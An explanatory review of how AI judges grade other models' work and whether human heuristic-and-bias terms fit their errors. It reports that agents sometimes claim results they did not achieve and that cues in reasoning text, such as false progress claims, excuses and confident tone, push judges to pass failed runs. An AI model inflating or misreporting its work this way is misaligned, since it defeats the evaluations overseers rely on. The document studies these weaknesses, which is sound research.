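# Human judgement heuristics as analogies for errors in AI grading

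## How AI models grade work, and what psychologists mean by a heuristic

An AI judge is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that grades work, usually the work of another AI model. Developers use its verdicts to compare models, to decide which outputs to reward in training and to select text for training later models. These verdicts often agree with what a careful person would say. But they can also be affected by cues, which are features of the text that have no bearing on whether the work is correct, such as a confident tone, a claim of progress or an excuse. When researchers find an AI judge responding to a cue, they tend to give the error a name from psychology, such as anchoring or confirmation bias. Using such a name implies that the machine's mistake resembles a known human one. Checking whether it does requires knowing how the grading works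 and what psychologists meant by their terms.

### Three forms of grading

In the simplest form of grading, the judge reads one answer, along with the question and some instructions, and returns a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical template, which asks for step-by-step analysis and then a whole number from 1 to 10. In the pairwise form, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise choices are central to collecting preferences for training, while scores matter more when the absolute level is important, as in marking a student's solution against a rubric.

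Pass-or-fail grading is common for agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in steps, such as using a website or repairing a database. An agent's trajectory is the record of what it saw, what it did and the reasoning text it wrote along the way, often called chain of thought. The judge reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent completed the task.

A program can mark a multiplication by comparing the answer with the key. Open-ended work is harder to grade because, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out, two valid answers may look quite different. Older automatic measures handle this badly. ROUGE, a standard score for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text, so a summary with the right vocabulary and a false date can score well. People do better, but *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai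 and colleagues, 2026) describes human grading as slow and costly, with graders who often disagree, and training may need grades continuously. A language model can follow written instructions on almost any text at machine speed, which is the main reason to use AI judges, and a good one. However, according to El Filali and Bedar, the evaluation inherits any biases the judge model has.

Judging agents is harder still. A trajectory is usually text, but success often depends on something outside it, such as a file, a database record or the state of a web page. An agent may write that it saved a file when no file exists. You et al. call a judge passive if it works only from the material it is given, and contrast it with newer judges that can use tools to open the file themselves. For a passive judge, the agent's account of a step may be the only evidence about that step, and it also contains the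 cues.

### Heuristic, bias and the standard each needs

The vocabulary of heuristics and biases comes from two psychologists at the Hebrew University. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people who must estimate a probability or a quantity rely on a small number of heuristics, rules of thumb that replace a hard judgement with an easier one. Their first example was that people judge an object to be closer the more sharply they see it. This heuristic has some validity, since distant things do look blurrier than near ones, but it also produces a bias, a predictable error in which people overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on clear days.

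Two of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments resemble a grader's situation. In one, people read short personality sketches, supposedly of members of a group of engineers and lawyers, and estimated the chance that each person was an engineer. Some participants were told that engineers made up 70% of the group, and others were told 30%. Without a sketch, people sensibly answered 70% and 30%. When the sketch gave no clue to the person's profession, they answered 50% in both conditions, ignoring the proportion they had been told. In the other experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce this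 effect, which Tversky and Kahneman named anchoring.

In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) defined a heuristic more precisely, as judging a related attribute in place of the one in question because the related one comes to mind more readily. People normally do not notice the substitution. One test used a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each, and another ranked them by how likely he was to be studying each. The average rankings correlated at .97, even though resemblance was a bad guide to probability here. The experimenters had written the sketch to fit the less populated fields, and the second group had reason to distrust the sketch. That group had apparently judged how likely each field was by how closely Tom resembled its students.

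Kahneman's tighter definition of a heuristic requires that one attribute be assessed in place of another. This excludes anchoring, where a number sways the estimate but the attribute being estimated stays the same. A bias can therefore exist without a heuristic in Kahneman's sense. An experiment in which a cue changes an AI judge's verdict may show a bias, but to show a heuristic it would also have to identify what the judge was assessing instead of quality.

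A judgement can be off only relative to some standard. One standard is the correct answer. A surveyor can measure the distance to the mountain, and tests can show whether an agent's repair works. We can also find fault with a judgement without knowing the correct answer, if the judgement changes when it should not. Kahneman uses the term invariance for the requirement that irrelevant features not affect a choice. For AI judges, the clearest example of an irrelevant feature is the order in which two answers appear. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and 14.7% of those from MiniMax-M2.7, a much better judge.

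Deciding which changes are irrelevant can be difficult, though. Kahneman concedes that no general rule determines when two problems are "the same", and says that he and Tversky avoided the issue by counting only cases that people, on reflection, considered effectively identical. Reversing the order of two answers easily meets that standard, but adding an agent's explanation that a website was down does not, because the explanation may be true and a judge may be right to give it some weight.

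Some research on language models uses neither standard. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, gave 45 models scenarios based on eight human biases and counted an answer as biased if it fitted the expected pattern, whether or not it was correct. Between 17.8% and 57.3% of answers fitted the pattern, depending on the model. This measures resemblance to a human tendency, so a model could score badly while giving defensible answers.

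Psychologists disagree about how much error the human experiments revealed. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, objected that Kahneman and Tversky held people to needlessly narrow norms and explained the results with heuristics too vague to test. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, answered that many of their standards were objective measurements, and that only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 article involved the subjective probabilities to which Gigerenzer objected. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define a heuristic as an efficient process that ignores part of the information, and hold that only experiments can show how well it works in an uncertain world. Simple rules sometimes beat full statistical models. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme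 priors*, proved that popular heuristics amount to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong prior beliefs, and found that less extreme versions performed better. In AI grading, a cue may likewise predict quality fairly well in one pool of work and poorly in another, so an AI judge's error rate is specific to the setting in which it was measured.

### The paired test

Researchers test whether a cue affects a judge's verdicts by keeping the work the same, changing the cue and counting the verdicts that change. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate this old logic with a mountain that looks closer on a clear day than on a hazy one. The distance is constant, so the haze must account for the difference. *Context Over Content* (2026) describes the same design for AI judges, in which 1,520 responses stayed the same while a single sentence about the consequences of the verdict varied.

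Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether a supposed expert's verdict could sway AI judges of agents. Their trajectories came from tasks with an automatic check, so they knew the right verdict independently of the judge. The judge first graded each trajectory three times without a cue, and the majority verdict counted. It then graded the same trajectory three more times with a note saying that an expert had reached the opposite verdict. A language model can give different answers to identical input, and taking the majority of three reduces that noise but does not eliminate it. A flip rate of a few per cent therefore means little unless the judge changes its verdict less often than that without a cue.

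Two rates recur in this work. The false positive rate is the share of failed tasks that a judge marks as successful. (*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses "false-accept rate" for the equivalent error on single checklist items.) Brown and colleagues define the harmful flip rate as the share of items graded correctly without the cue that the judge grades wrongly with it. In their experiments it reached 40%. A harmful flip can turn a correct fail into a pass or a correct pass into a fail. The rate leaves out helpful flips, in which the cue happens to correct a mistake.

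Neither rate can be calculated without an answer key. Brown and colleagues asked a judge which kinds of error a failed run contained, but they had no independent list of the correct answers, so they could report only how far the cue moved the judge from its own earlier answer. Flip rates also depend on the format of the verdict. *Jagged Judges* (2026) challenged judges after they gave a verdict and found that two-way verdicts, such as safe or unsafe, flipped three to four times as often as ratings on a scale under most levels of pressure in a single turn, so flip rates from studies with different formats are not directly comparable.

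### Separating leniency from poor discrimination

A judge's false positive rate, the share of failed work it passes, can rise because the judge has become worse at telling good work from bad or because it has become more generous to all work. Judges can differ a great deal in generosity while mostly agreeing about which work is better. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), two AI judges scored the same 2,070 trajectories. On one measure, from 0 to 1, their scores correlated at about .92, but their averages were .43 and .60.

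Signal detection theory separates these two properties for yes-or-no verdicts. Psychologists apply it wherever someone has to tell two kinds of stimulus apart, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the arithmetic. Imagine that each piece of work leaves the judge with an impression of quality, a point on a line. The impressions from bad work form a bell curve. Those from good work form a second curve of the same width, further to the right, and the two overlap. The judge says "good" whenever the impression lies to the right of some cut-off. Let H be the rate at which the judge says "good" to good work, and F the rate at which it says "good" to bad work, which is the false positive rate. Then:

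- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(.50) is 0, z(.80) is 0.84 and z(.20) is −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and a judge with a d′ of zero is guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means that the judge says "good" readily. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies these measures to AI judges but treats "reject" as the positive answer, so a negative c there means that the judge rejects readily. Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, researchers commonly add half a case to every cell of the table of verdicts before calculating the rates.

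As an invented example, suppose a judge grades 1,000 successful runs and 1,000 failed ones, and a cue makes every run containing it look 0.44 standard deviations better.

| Condition | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | .80 | .20 | 80.0% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Cue in every run | .90 | .344 | 77.8% | 1.68 | −0.44 |
| Cue in failed runs only | .80 | .344 | 72.8% | 1.24 | −0.22 |

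With the cue in every run, z(.90) is 1.28 and z(.344) is −0.40, so d′ is still 1.68. The judge separates good work from bad as well as before, but its criterion has moved from 0 to −0.44, and it now passes 344 failed runs, up from 200. Accuracy falls only slightly, because the judge also passes 100 more of the successful runs. If the cue never turned a pass into a fail, 144 of the 1,600 previously correct verdicts are now wrong, a harmful flip rate of 9%. The loss of accuracy is also small because the runs are evenly split between successes and failures. In a pool where nine runs out of ten had failed, the same shift would reduce accuracy from 80% to 68%.

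H and F would be unchanged if the cue lowered the judge's cut-off by 0.44 instead of changing its impressions. The two formulas therefore cannot show whether a lenient judge sees more merit in the work or applies a lower standard.

In the last row of the table, only the failed runs contain the cue. Its effect on each run that contains it is unchanged, but sensitivity falls to 1.24. A researcher who added an excuse only to failed runs would therefore conclude that excuses make the judge worse at telling successful runs from failed ones, while one who added it to every run would conclude that excuses make the judge more lenient. Outside experiments, the effect depends on how agents write, and agents that have failed have more reason to make excuses.

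## Which human heuristics have been matched to which cues in AI grading

Researchers have been using terms from psychology to name the errors of AI judges since at least June 2023. Some found an error in a model and then looked for a similar human error. Others started with human biases and designed a test for each. Several of the names don't fit the experiments well, and some describe the person making a claim even though the assessor makes the error.

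### The first borrowed names

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three biases in AI judges that compare chatbots' answers. Position bias means favouring an answer because of where it appears, and verbosity bias means favouring a longer answer even when it is no better. The third is a judge's preference for its own answers, which the paper calls "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology for people's tendency to see themselves in an unduly favourable light.

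The evidence for position bias and verbosity bias was strong. GPT-4 was the most consistent of the three judges, yet it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of pairs, though the answers in each pair were very similar. When Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers without adding information, two of the judges preferred the padded version 91% of the time. The evidence for self-enhancement bias, the only one of the three whose name came from psychology, was much weaker. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some models other than themselves. Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether the bias existed. A controlled test would require rewriting one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality, which is hard to do.

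A few months later, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) started from human biases in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. In their benchmark, CoBBLEr, 16 models answered 50 questions and then judged one another's answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. Koo and colleagues tested for six biases. Order bias, salience bias and egocentric bias concern the same cues as position, verbosity and self-enhancement bias, so the field already had two sets of names for them. The other three were the bandwagon effect, attentional bias and compassion fade. The bandwagon effect is the tendency to follow a majority, which they tested with a false statistic about which answer most people preferred. They tested attentional bias with an irrelevant remark about one of the models.

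Koo and colleagues found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. That figure is easy to misread, because a judge choosing at random would have scored about 25% on most of the measures and 50% on the length measure. The 40% is also an average across very different models. When given a false statistic about which answer most people preferred, ChatGPT sided with the supposed majority in 86% of cases and GPT-4 in none.

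They also gave people four of the tests, and concluded that people were less biased than the models on average. They compared people directly with Vicuna, a fairly small model. People followed the false majority in 47% of cases and Vicuna in 81%, while the irrelevant remark swayed people in 35% of cases and Vicuna in 78%. But GPT-4's rate was zero on both tests. Some 2023 models were therefore much easier to sway than people and at least one was much harder, which counts against any claim that AI judges in general share a human weakness.

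Compassion fade means something very different in AI grading than in psychology, where it is a decline in empathy as the number of individuals who need help increases. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that they modified the definition. In CoBBLEr, it means that a judge's verdicts change when the judge is given the real names of the models that wrote the answers instead of labels such as "System A". Nobody in this test needs help, and the number of individuals does not vary. The influence of a familiar brand would be a closer human parallel, but familiarity may not be the cause, since Koo and colleagues concede that random names might have had a similar effect. Later researchers have nevertheless kept both the name and the new definition.

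### Twelve biases in one benchmark

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected twelve biases in a benchmark called CALM, drawing heavily on earlier studies. An appendix credits names including "authority bias" and "beauty bias" to one of those studies, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Guiming Chen, Shunian Chen and colleagues, 2024), which compared human and AI judges. Fake references and rich formatting swayed both, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026). Testing the same cue on people and models gives better support for using a human name than a resemblance between a model's error and a textbook definition, although people and models could still respond to the cue for different reasons.

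About half of CALM's twelve biases have no particular human counterpart. One is the effect of having a judge reason step by step before giving its verdict, and another is a change in score when the judge learns that an answer has been revised. The psychological names are mostly those from CoBBLEr, along with authority bias, which Ye and colleagues define as giving more credibility to statements by authority figures regardless of the evidence. They tested it with invented citations.

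For most of the biases, Ye and colleagues asked six judges to compare two answers, then repeated the comparison once with a cue added and once with nothing changed. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the cue was added, and the consistency rate is the share that stayed the same when nothing changed. No judge was robust to every cue. Claude-3.5 generally resisted the cues best, but it kept only 61% of its verdicts when told which answer a majority preferred, the lowest rate of the six judges.

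GPT-4-Turbo changed 14.2% of its verdicts in the test for compassion fade, which used famous names. It changed 14.4% on the same dataset when the prompt stayed the same, so the names had no visible effect on how often its verdicts changed. In the test with a claimed majority, it changed 36% of its verdicts, far more than repetition could explain.

Ye and colleagues found that their judges reacted strongly to emotional language, and they suggest that this may reflect the affect heuristic, in which people judge a thing by the feelings it arouses in them. The direction of the effect does not obviously support this. Emotional wording usually lowered the judges' accuracy when it was in the better answer and raised it when it was in the worse one, so the judges were mostly marking emotional answers down. The affect heuristic also concerns the feelings of the person judging, whereas the experiment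 varied the tone of the text. A mathematics teacher might mark down an angrily worded solution for its style without feeling anything.

### The same tests on newer judges

In October 2026 Lukassen and colleagues tested for nine of CALM's biases in seven language-model judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Most of these are language models retrained for this purpose. Lukassen and colleagues left out the three biases that concern a judge's own reasoning or answers, because typed decision models write neither.

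They improved on CALM in two ways. First, they subtracted the number of verdicts that changed on a simple repeat from the number that changed when the cue was added, and counted the remainder as a bias only if its entire 95% interval was above five verdicts in 100. Second, they put some cues on the better answer as well as the worse one. A judge that marks answers down for having citations will reach the right verdict when the citation is on the worse answer, so it will look robust or even unusually accurate. The error appears only when the citation is on the better answer.

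The table shows how many verdicts in 100 each cue changed beyond those that changed on repetition.

| Cue | CALM's name for the bias | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in reversed order | Position | 37 | 21 | 1–6 | 8–24 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | Bandwagon | 15 | 3 | 1–6 | 3–27 |
| Name of a strong model on the worse answer | Compassion fade | 10 | 6 | 1–6 | 2–21 |
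| Emotional tone in either answer | Sentiment | 17 | 30 | 29–38 | 24–39 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | Authority | 7 | 14 | 26–35 | 8–38 |
| Padding in the better answer | Verbosity | 7 | 4 | 10–19 | 2–14 |

None of the five 2026 judges had a position, bandwagon or compassion-fade bias by this standard. Two of these three names came from lists of human biases, but the errors faded within two years, which suggests they were not a fixed feature of machines trained on human writing. Emotional tone still had a large effect. Lukassen and colleagues caution that rewriting an answer in an emotional tone may also have made it less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable.

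Invented citations now have the opposite effect to the one that "authority bias" describes. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often when it contained an invented citation, but GPT-4o and the 2026 judges chose such answers less often, the 2026 judges by 14 to 39 percentage points. It is unclear whether this is an error, because the citations were fake and some were implausible, so a judge may have been right to distrust them. Only a test with real citations could settle this. GPT-3.5 Turbo also rewarded padding, which fits the definition of verbosity bias, but all five 2026 judges penalised padding when it was in the better answer.

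Every typed decision model was biased in at least three of the twelve tests, and the most biased failed eight. Emotional tone and position affected all eight models. When the better answer had an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The claimed majority changed only 6 verdicts in 100 from Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, but 26 and 27 from two typed decision models built on it. Lukassen and colleagues cannot say which step in the conversion caused the difference. Still, naming an error after a human heuristic suggests that it is a stable trait of the judge, whereas this error grew fourfold when developers changed how the same underlying model gives its verdicts.

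CALM's test for "diversity bias" attaches a note to one answer about the identity of the assistant that supposedly wrote it, for example that the assistant is a refugee. Lukassen and colleagues added a control that CALM lacked, a note with the same form that said "software engineer". For the typed decision models, the notes about identity changed no more verdicts than this neutral one did, so the models were apparently reacting to the presence of a note rather than to particular groups.

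### A scheme for agents' reasoning text

CoBBLEr and CALM test judges on answers to questions. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers at the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois also applied terms for human biases to judges of agents. They sorted cues in the agents' reasoning text by the heuristic each seems to engage. Two cues concern only the style of the reasoning: a confident, fluent tone and visible deliberation. The other three change the text's claims about the task or the agent's surroundings. In the table below, the first two columns give their scheme, and the third shows whose bias each term describes when psychologists apply it to people.

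| Cue in the reasoning text | Human name | Whose bias it is in people |
|---|---|---|
| Confident tone and fluency | Fluency-based heuristic | The listener's: well-expressed claims seem more credible |
| Visible deliberation | Effort heuristic | The evaluator's: work seems better if it appears to have taken more effort |
| Claimed progress | Truth bias | The listener's: statements seem true more often than is warranted |
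| Blaming the environment | Self-serving bias | The speaker's: people blame circumstances for their own failures |
| Task redefinition | Framing effects | The decision-maker's: a choice depends on how someone has described it |

The researchers found that changes to the reasoning text alone moved verdicts towards success, and that false claims generally did so more than tone.

They write that they "do not claim LLM judges possess human cognitive biases or psychological states", and that they use the biases as analogies for grading that relies on surface cues. Their position is more modest than that of Ye and colleagues, who suggest that biases in language models may originate in the limits of human thinking. The scheme needs only a useful resemblance between human and LLM errors, so evidence against a human-like process inside the judge would not refute it.

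The rest of the paper is less guarded and describes four of the five cues as exploiting a heuristic or an effect in the judge. That wording is misleading if the resemblance to human judgement is only an analogy. The paper also describes the categories as "grounded in cognitive bias literature" but cites no work of psychology. Its experiments can show that a judge responds to claimed progress, but not that "truth bias" is a good name for the response, because that depends on what psychologists have found about truth bias in people.

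The scheme also combines some qualities that psychologists would want to separate, such as confidence and fluency, which share a row even though a fluent text can express doubt. If a judge favours text that is both confident and fluent, the experiment does not show which quality mattered, so it is unclear which human heuristic is the better match.

### The speaker's error and the listener's

"Overconfidence", a common label for the problem with confident AI text, describes some errors but not the mistake of a judge that believes an agent too readily.

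An AI judge reading an agent's confident account is in the position of a customer whose roofer says that a repair is certain to hold. The roofer is overconfident if such repairs fail more often than the assurance implies. The customer makes a different mistake by giving the roofer's assured manner more weight than it deserves. Either mistake can occur without the other. A cautious customer may avoid harm from an overconfident roofer by asking for an inspection. A dishonest roofer who knows that the repair is poor is not overconfident, yet may still convince the customer.

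Researchers measure the two errors differently. They test for overconfidence by comparing how sure a speaker claims to be with how often the speaker is right. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of biases in language models, accordingly lists poor calibration between confidence and accuracy among the biases of the model being tested. Researchers test for the listener's error with the paired test, using tone as the cue. A finding that agents overstate their chances of success therefore does not show that judges believe them.

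An AI judge can make both errors, because it acts as a speaker when it gives a verdict. Results from typed decision models, which attach a probability to each verdict, suggest that judges more prone to one error are not more prone to the other. On one set of questions, Solar Decide was 90% sure of its verdicts on average but right in only 67% of cases, the worst calibration of the eight models that Lukassen and colleagues tested. Yet cues changed an average of only 7.8 in 100 of its verdicts, compared with 10.6 to 13.4 for the other typed decision models. Solar Decide also changed many verdicts at random, so its average is imprecise, but across the eight models better calibration was not associated with less bias.

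Most of the names in the table of reasoning-text cues describe errors made by someone who receives information and assesses it. The bandwagon effect is also such an error, and so is anchoring, which *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) applies to judges that see an earlier score. These names may still prove wrong for other reasons, but they correctly match the AI judge to the person who makes the error in the human case.

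Self-serving bias explains why a person who has failed a task might blame the tools, but not why a supervisor would accept the excuse. The judge gains no credit and escapes no blame by passing another model's failed run. In a paired test there may be no biased speaker at all, since a researcher can add an excuse to a run whose agent never made one, and the judge's verdict may still change. *Gaming the Judge* reflects this difference in its wording, saying that blaming the environment "corresponds to" self-serving bias but describing the other four cues as exploiting something in the judge. Its scheme uses the term to label the excuse and has no name for the judge's error.

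The term would better suit a judge grading its own work, because the speaker and the judge would then be the same model. In CALM, Ye and colleagues found that five of the six judges they tested scored their own answers between 4% and 9% higher than other models scored them, while ChatGPT scored its own 17% lower. These figures do not isolate favouritism, because a judge that was generous to everyone would also score its own answers higher than other judges did.

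When a judge model grades another model's run, the relevant human experiments are those in which people assess someone else's excuse. People's habit of excusing themselves could help explain why agents trained on human writing make excuses, but it gives no reason to expect a judge to accept them.

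## Four views of what the comparison with human bias shows

Researchers disagree about what it shows when an AI judge makes an error that resembles a human one. Some think that models learned the bias from people. Others treat human biases only as a source of ideas for tests. A more sceptical group holds that we learn little about a model by applying a psychological term to it until someone has checked that the term means the same thing for models. Work on how people decide whom to believe suggests a fourth view, that relying on a speaker's confidence or report is often sensible and the mistake is relying on it too much. A researcher can hold more than one of these views, but they lead to different expectations about experiments.

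### Inheritance

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, most of which people wrote. Developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. If the writing and ratings reflect human shortcuts, a model that fits them well should pick up those shortcuts too.

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) studied how ChatGPT-3 retells stories. In a transmission chain, each participant retells the previous participant's version, as in the game of telephone, and some kinds of content survive better than others. ChatGPT-3 showed preferences similar to people's, which Acerbi and Stubbersfield took as a sign that such content is widespread in its training data. They warned that models could magnify people's taste for material that is appealing but not necessarily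 informative.

For grading, the most relevant case is truth bias. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) asked people and models whether messages were honest. People judged roughly 60% of the messages honest, while models judged between 67% and 99% honest. GPT-4 also failed to suspect deception unless someone raised the possibility. As Barkett, Long and Thakur report in *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025), Markowitz and Hancock argue that the bias probably emerged while the models were learning from human language, and predict that it will persist as models advance. On this account, an AI judge tends to believe an agent's claims because it learned from the language of people, who tend to believe what they are told.

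Inheritance would also explain why human biases turn up in so many models. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of them. It would be a strange coincidence if each bias had its own technical cause. But "at least some" of 20 models is an easy standard to meet, and a bias that most models lacked would hardly look like a common inheritance.

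Human ratings pass human bias to a model less directly than human writing does. Barkett and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models learn to flatter because the systems that stand in for human raters sometimes score flattery above truth. Learning to flatter doesn't give a model the raters' own weakness for flattery. A model would copy that weakness only if its training rewarded it for reaching the same verdicts as the raters. Such training is plausible for AI judges, since developers want them to agree with people.

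Two findings are hard to explain on the inheritance view. First, the models in Markowitz and Hancock's study were more truth-biased than people, whereas a model that simply copied human bias should be about as biased as people are. Second, models differ widely from one another. When Barkett and colleagues gave newer models a set of hotel reviews, half of them fake, the share judged truthful ranged from 45% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 91% for GPT-4.1. Both models had learned from human writing, so human writing alone can't explain the gap.

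### A working analogy

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, needed a way to find errors in models that write computer code. These models can produce widely varied programs, so counting wrong answers reveals little about the kinds of mistakes they tend to make. Jones and Steinhardt observed that Tversky and Kahneman had faced a similar difficulty with people and learned a great deal by asking well-chosen questions, "without complete mechanistic insight" into the mind. The same approach might work on a model.

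The researchers start with a human bias that suggests a way the model might fail. They then change the prompt in a way that should provoke that failure while leaving the task essentially the same, and check whether accuracy falls. Finally, they look for signs of the suspected failure in the wrong answers. In one experiment they asked Codex, an OpenAI model, to write simple arithmetic programs and give each one a misleading name, such as a name about multiplication for a program that should add. Codex had solved all of these problems without the names but solved fewer than 5% with them, and between 52% and 80% of its programs did what the name described.

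Kahneman's definition of a heuristic requires a substitution, and here the experimenters could see what Codex had used in place of the instructions. When an AI judge returns only "pass" or "fail", its output doesn't show what, if anything, it used in place of its instructions.

The analogy also helped researchers find a dangerous error. Jones and Steinhardt guessed that Codex, like people, would replace a complicated condition with a simpler one. They asked it for programs that would delete only the files that used every software package on a list. Codex was right on 90% of prompts when the list had one or two packages, but with three or more, it wrote programs that deleted the wrong files on at least 80% of prompts.

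The match with psychology can be very loose. In Tversky and Kahneman's framing experiment, people chose differently between the same options depending on whether the wording stressed lives saved or lives lost. In the version for code, Jones and Steinhardt put irrelevant code before the task, and Codex's accuracy fell from 33% to between 2% and 11%. The added code did not reframe the task. A psychologist might object to calling this framing, but the experiment still revealed a serious weakness, which is what matters on this view. Jones and Steinhardt themselves explain some of the errors without reference to human thinking. They suggest that a model that has learned to produce likely code may follow patterns common on GitHub, a code-sharing site, even when the user wants something else.

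*CogBias* takes a similar position in its discussion of limitations, saying that biases in models "functionally resemble" human ones but that the mechanisms "differ fundamentally". Models' biases come from statistical correlations in training data, it says, and people's come from evolution and limited mental resources. *Gaming the Judge* likewise disclaims any view about the judge's psychology. Yet the introduction to *CogBias* suggests that models may acquire the reasoning shortcuts embedded in human writing, which is the inheritance view. The two positions are compatible, because a bias could originate in human text and still work differently in the model. The claim that the mechanisms differ fundamentally is harder to reconcile with the later suggestion in *CogBias* that two groups of model biases parallel fast, automatic thinking and slower, deliberate thinking in people.

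A researcher who uses a list of human biases to look for model errors will find only the errors that the list suggests. Jones and Steinhardt acknowledge this, describing people as one "reference system" among several. They suggest that evolution or other complex systems might supply further ideas, and they expect that models will also err in ways that no familiar system does.

### Human terms need separate validation

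Researchers reported that GPT models had human-like moral preferences, such as saving more lives and saving people over animals. When others changed the labels on the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. Lin (2027), a psychologist at Yonsei University, opens *From Prompts to Constructs* with this example and uses the term "measurement phantom" for a regularity in a model's output that researchers mistake for a psychological phenomenon.

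Lin's framework combines two kinds of validity. The first concerns what a score means. A test of anxiety, for example, is valid in this sense only if the test-taker can be anxious and differences in anxiety cause differences in the score. The second concerns whether the experimental change produced the result, whether it would do so in other settings, and whether it was the change the theory is about. Psychologists have spent decades checking their tests on people, but none of that work shows what the same tests measure in a model.

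The bandwagon effect may have different causes in people and in models. Telling people that everyone agrees with a claim can activate a wish to belong or a fear of losing status. Lin argues that telling a model the same thing may only make words of agreement more probable. The answers change in both cases, but a psychologist who used the model's result to study conformity would be studying something else. Lin also warns that training data may include standard psychological tests, so a model could produce a humanlike result because it was trained on descriptions of the experiment.

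A measure must also be consistent before it can be valid. A test's reliability is its correlation with itself on a second occasion, and its correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. If a score for "susceptibility to authority" had a reliability of .40, its correlation with a judge's errors on real work could be no higher than √.40, or about .63, however well the name fit. A consistent measure can still be invalid. Lin points out that a clinical thermometer dipped in boiling water will give the same maximum reading every time.

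How much evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. Someone who uses a model to classify text mainly has to show that it does so accurately and consistently, because they are studying something other than the model. Likewise, a developer who uses an AI judge can measure its false positive rate without drawing on psychology. But attributing the judge's errors to truth bias is a claim about the model, and Lin would ask for evidence that the term applies. Claiming that the judge errs by the same process as people would require even more evidence.

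The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, agree that researchers can't simply transfer human tests to models, but they worry about anthropocentric bias, which means holding a model to human standards without justifying them. This differs from anthropomorphic bias, which is being too eager to see human qualities in a model. They describe two forms of anthropocentric bias.

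A language model can fail a test even when it has the ability being tested. In a study of grammar, people outperformed language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When a later researcher gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better. A comparison between people and AI judges could be unfair in the same way if, say, the people had time to think and the judge had to answer at once.

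The other form is to dismiss a model's ability because it uses a method that people don't. For example, a model that adds correctly by an unfamiliar but general procedure can still add. This puts Millière and Rathkopf somewhat at odds with Lin, who lists a difference in process as a threat to the validity of a test. If an AI judge believes claims too readily in the same circumstances as people, but for different reasons, it is unclear whether it has a truth bias. Lin's answer is to develop "computational analogs", concepts that keep a term's role in explanation without assuming the human mechanism. A computational truth bias would then have to predict when a judge will err, whatever causes the error.

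Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities are a reasonable place to start looking but shouldn't define what counts as an ability. This is their reply to an objection that someone who favours inheritance might raise, that a model which learned from people should be measured against people. In practice their position is close to Jones and Steinhardt's, except that Millière and Rathkopf expect researchers to revise the human categories, and perhaps abandon them, as they learn how models work.

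*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposes starting instead from the problem a language model was trained to solve. Biologists can predict an animal's abilities from the problems it evolved to solve. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, hide thousands of seeds a year, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than related birds that depend less on hidden food. A language model is trained to predict the next word of internet text, so it should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

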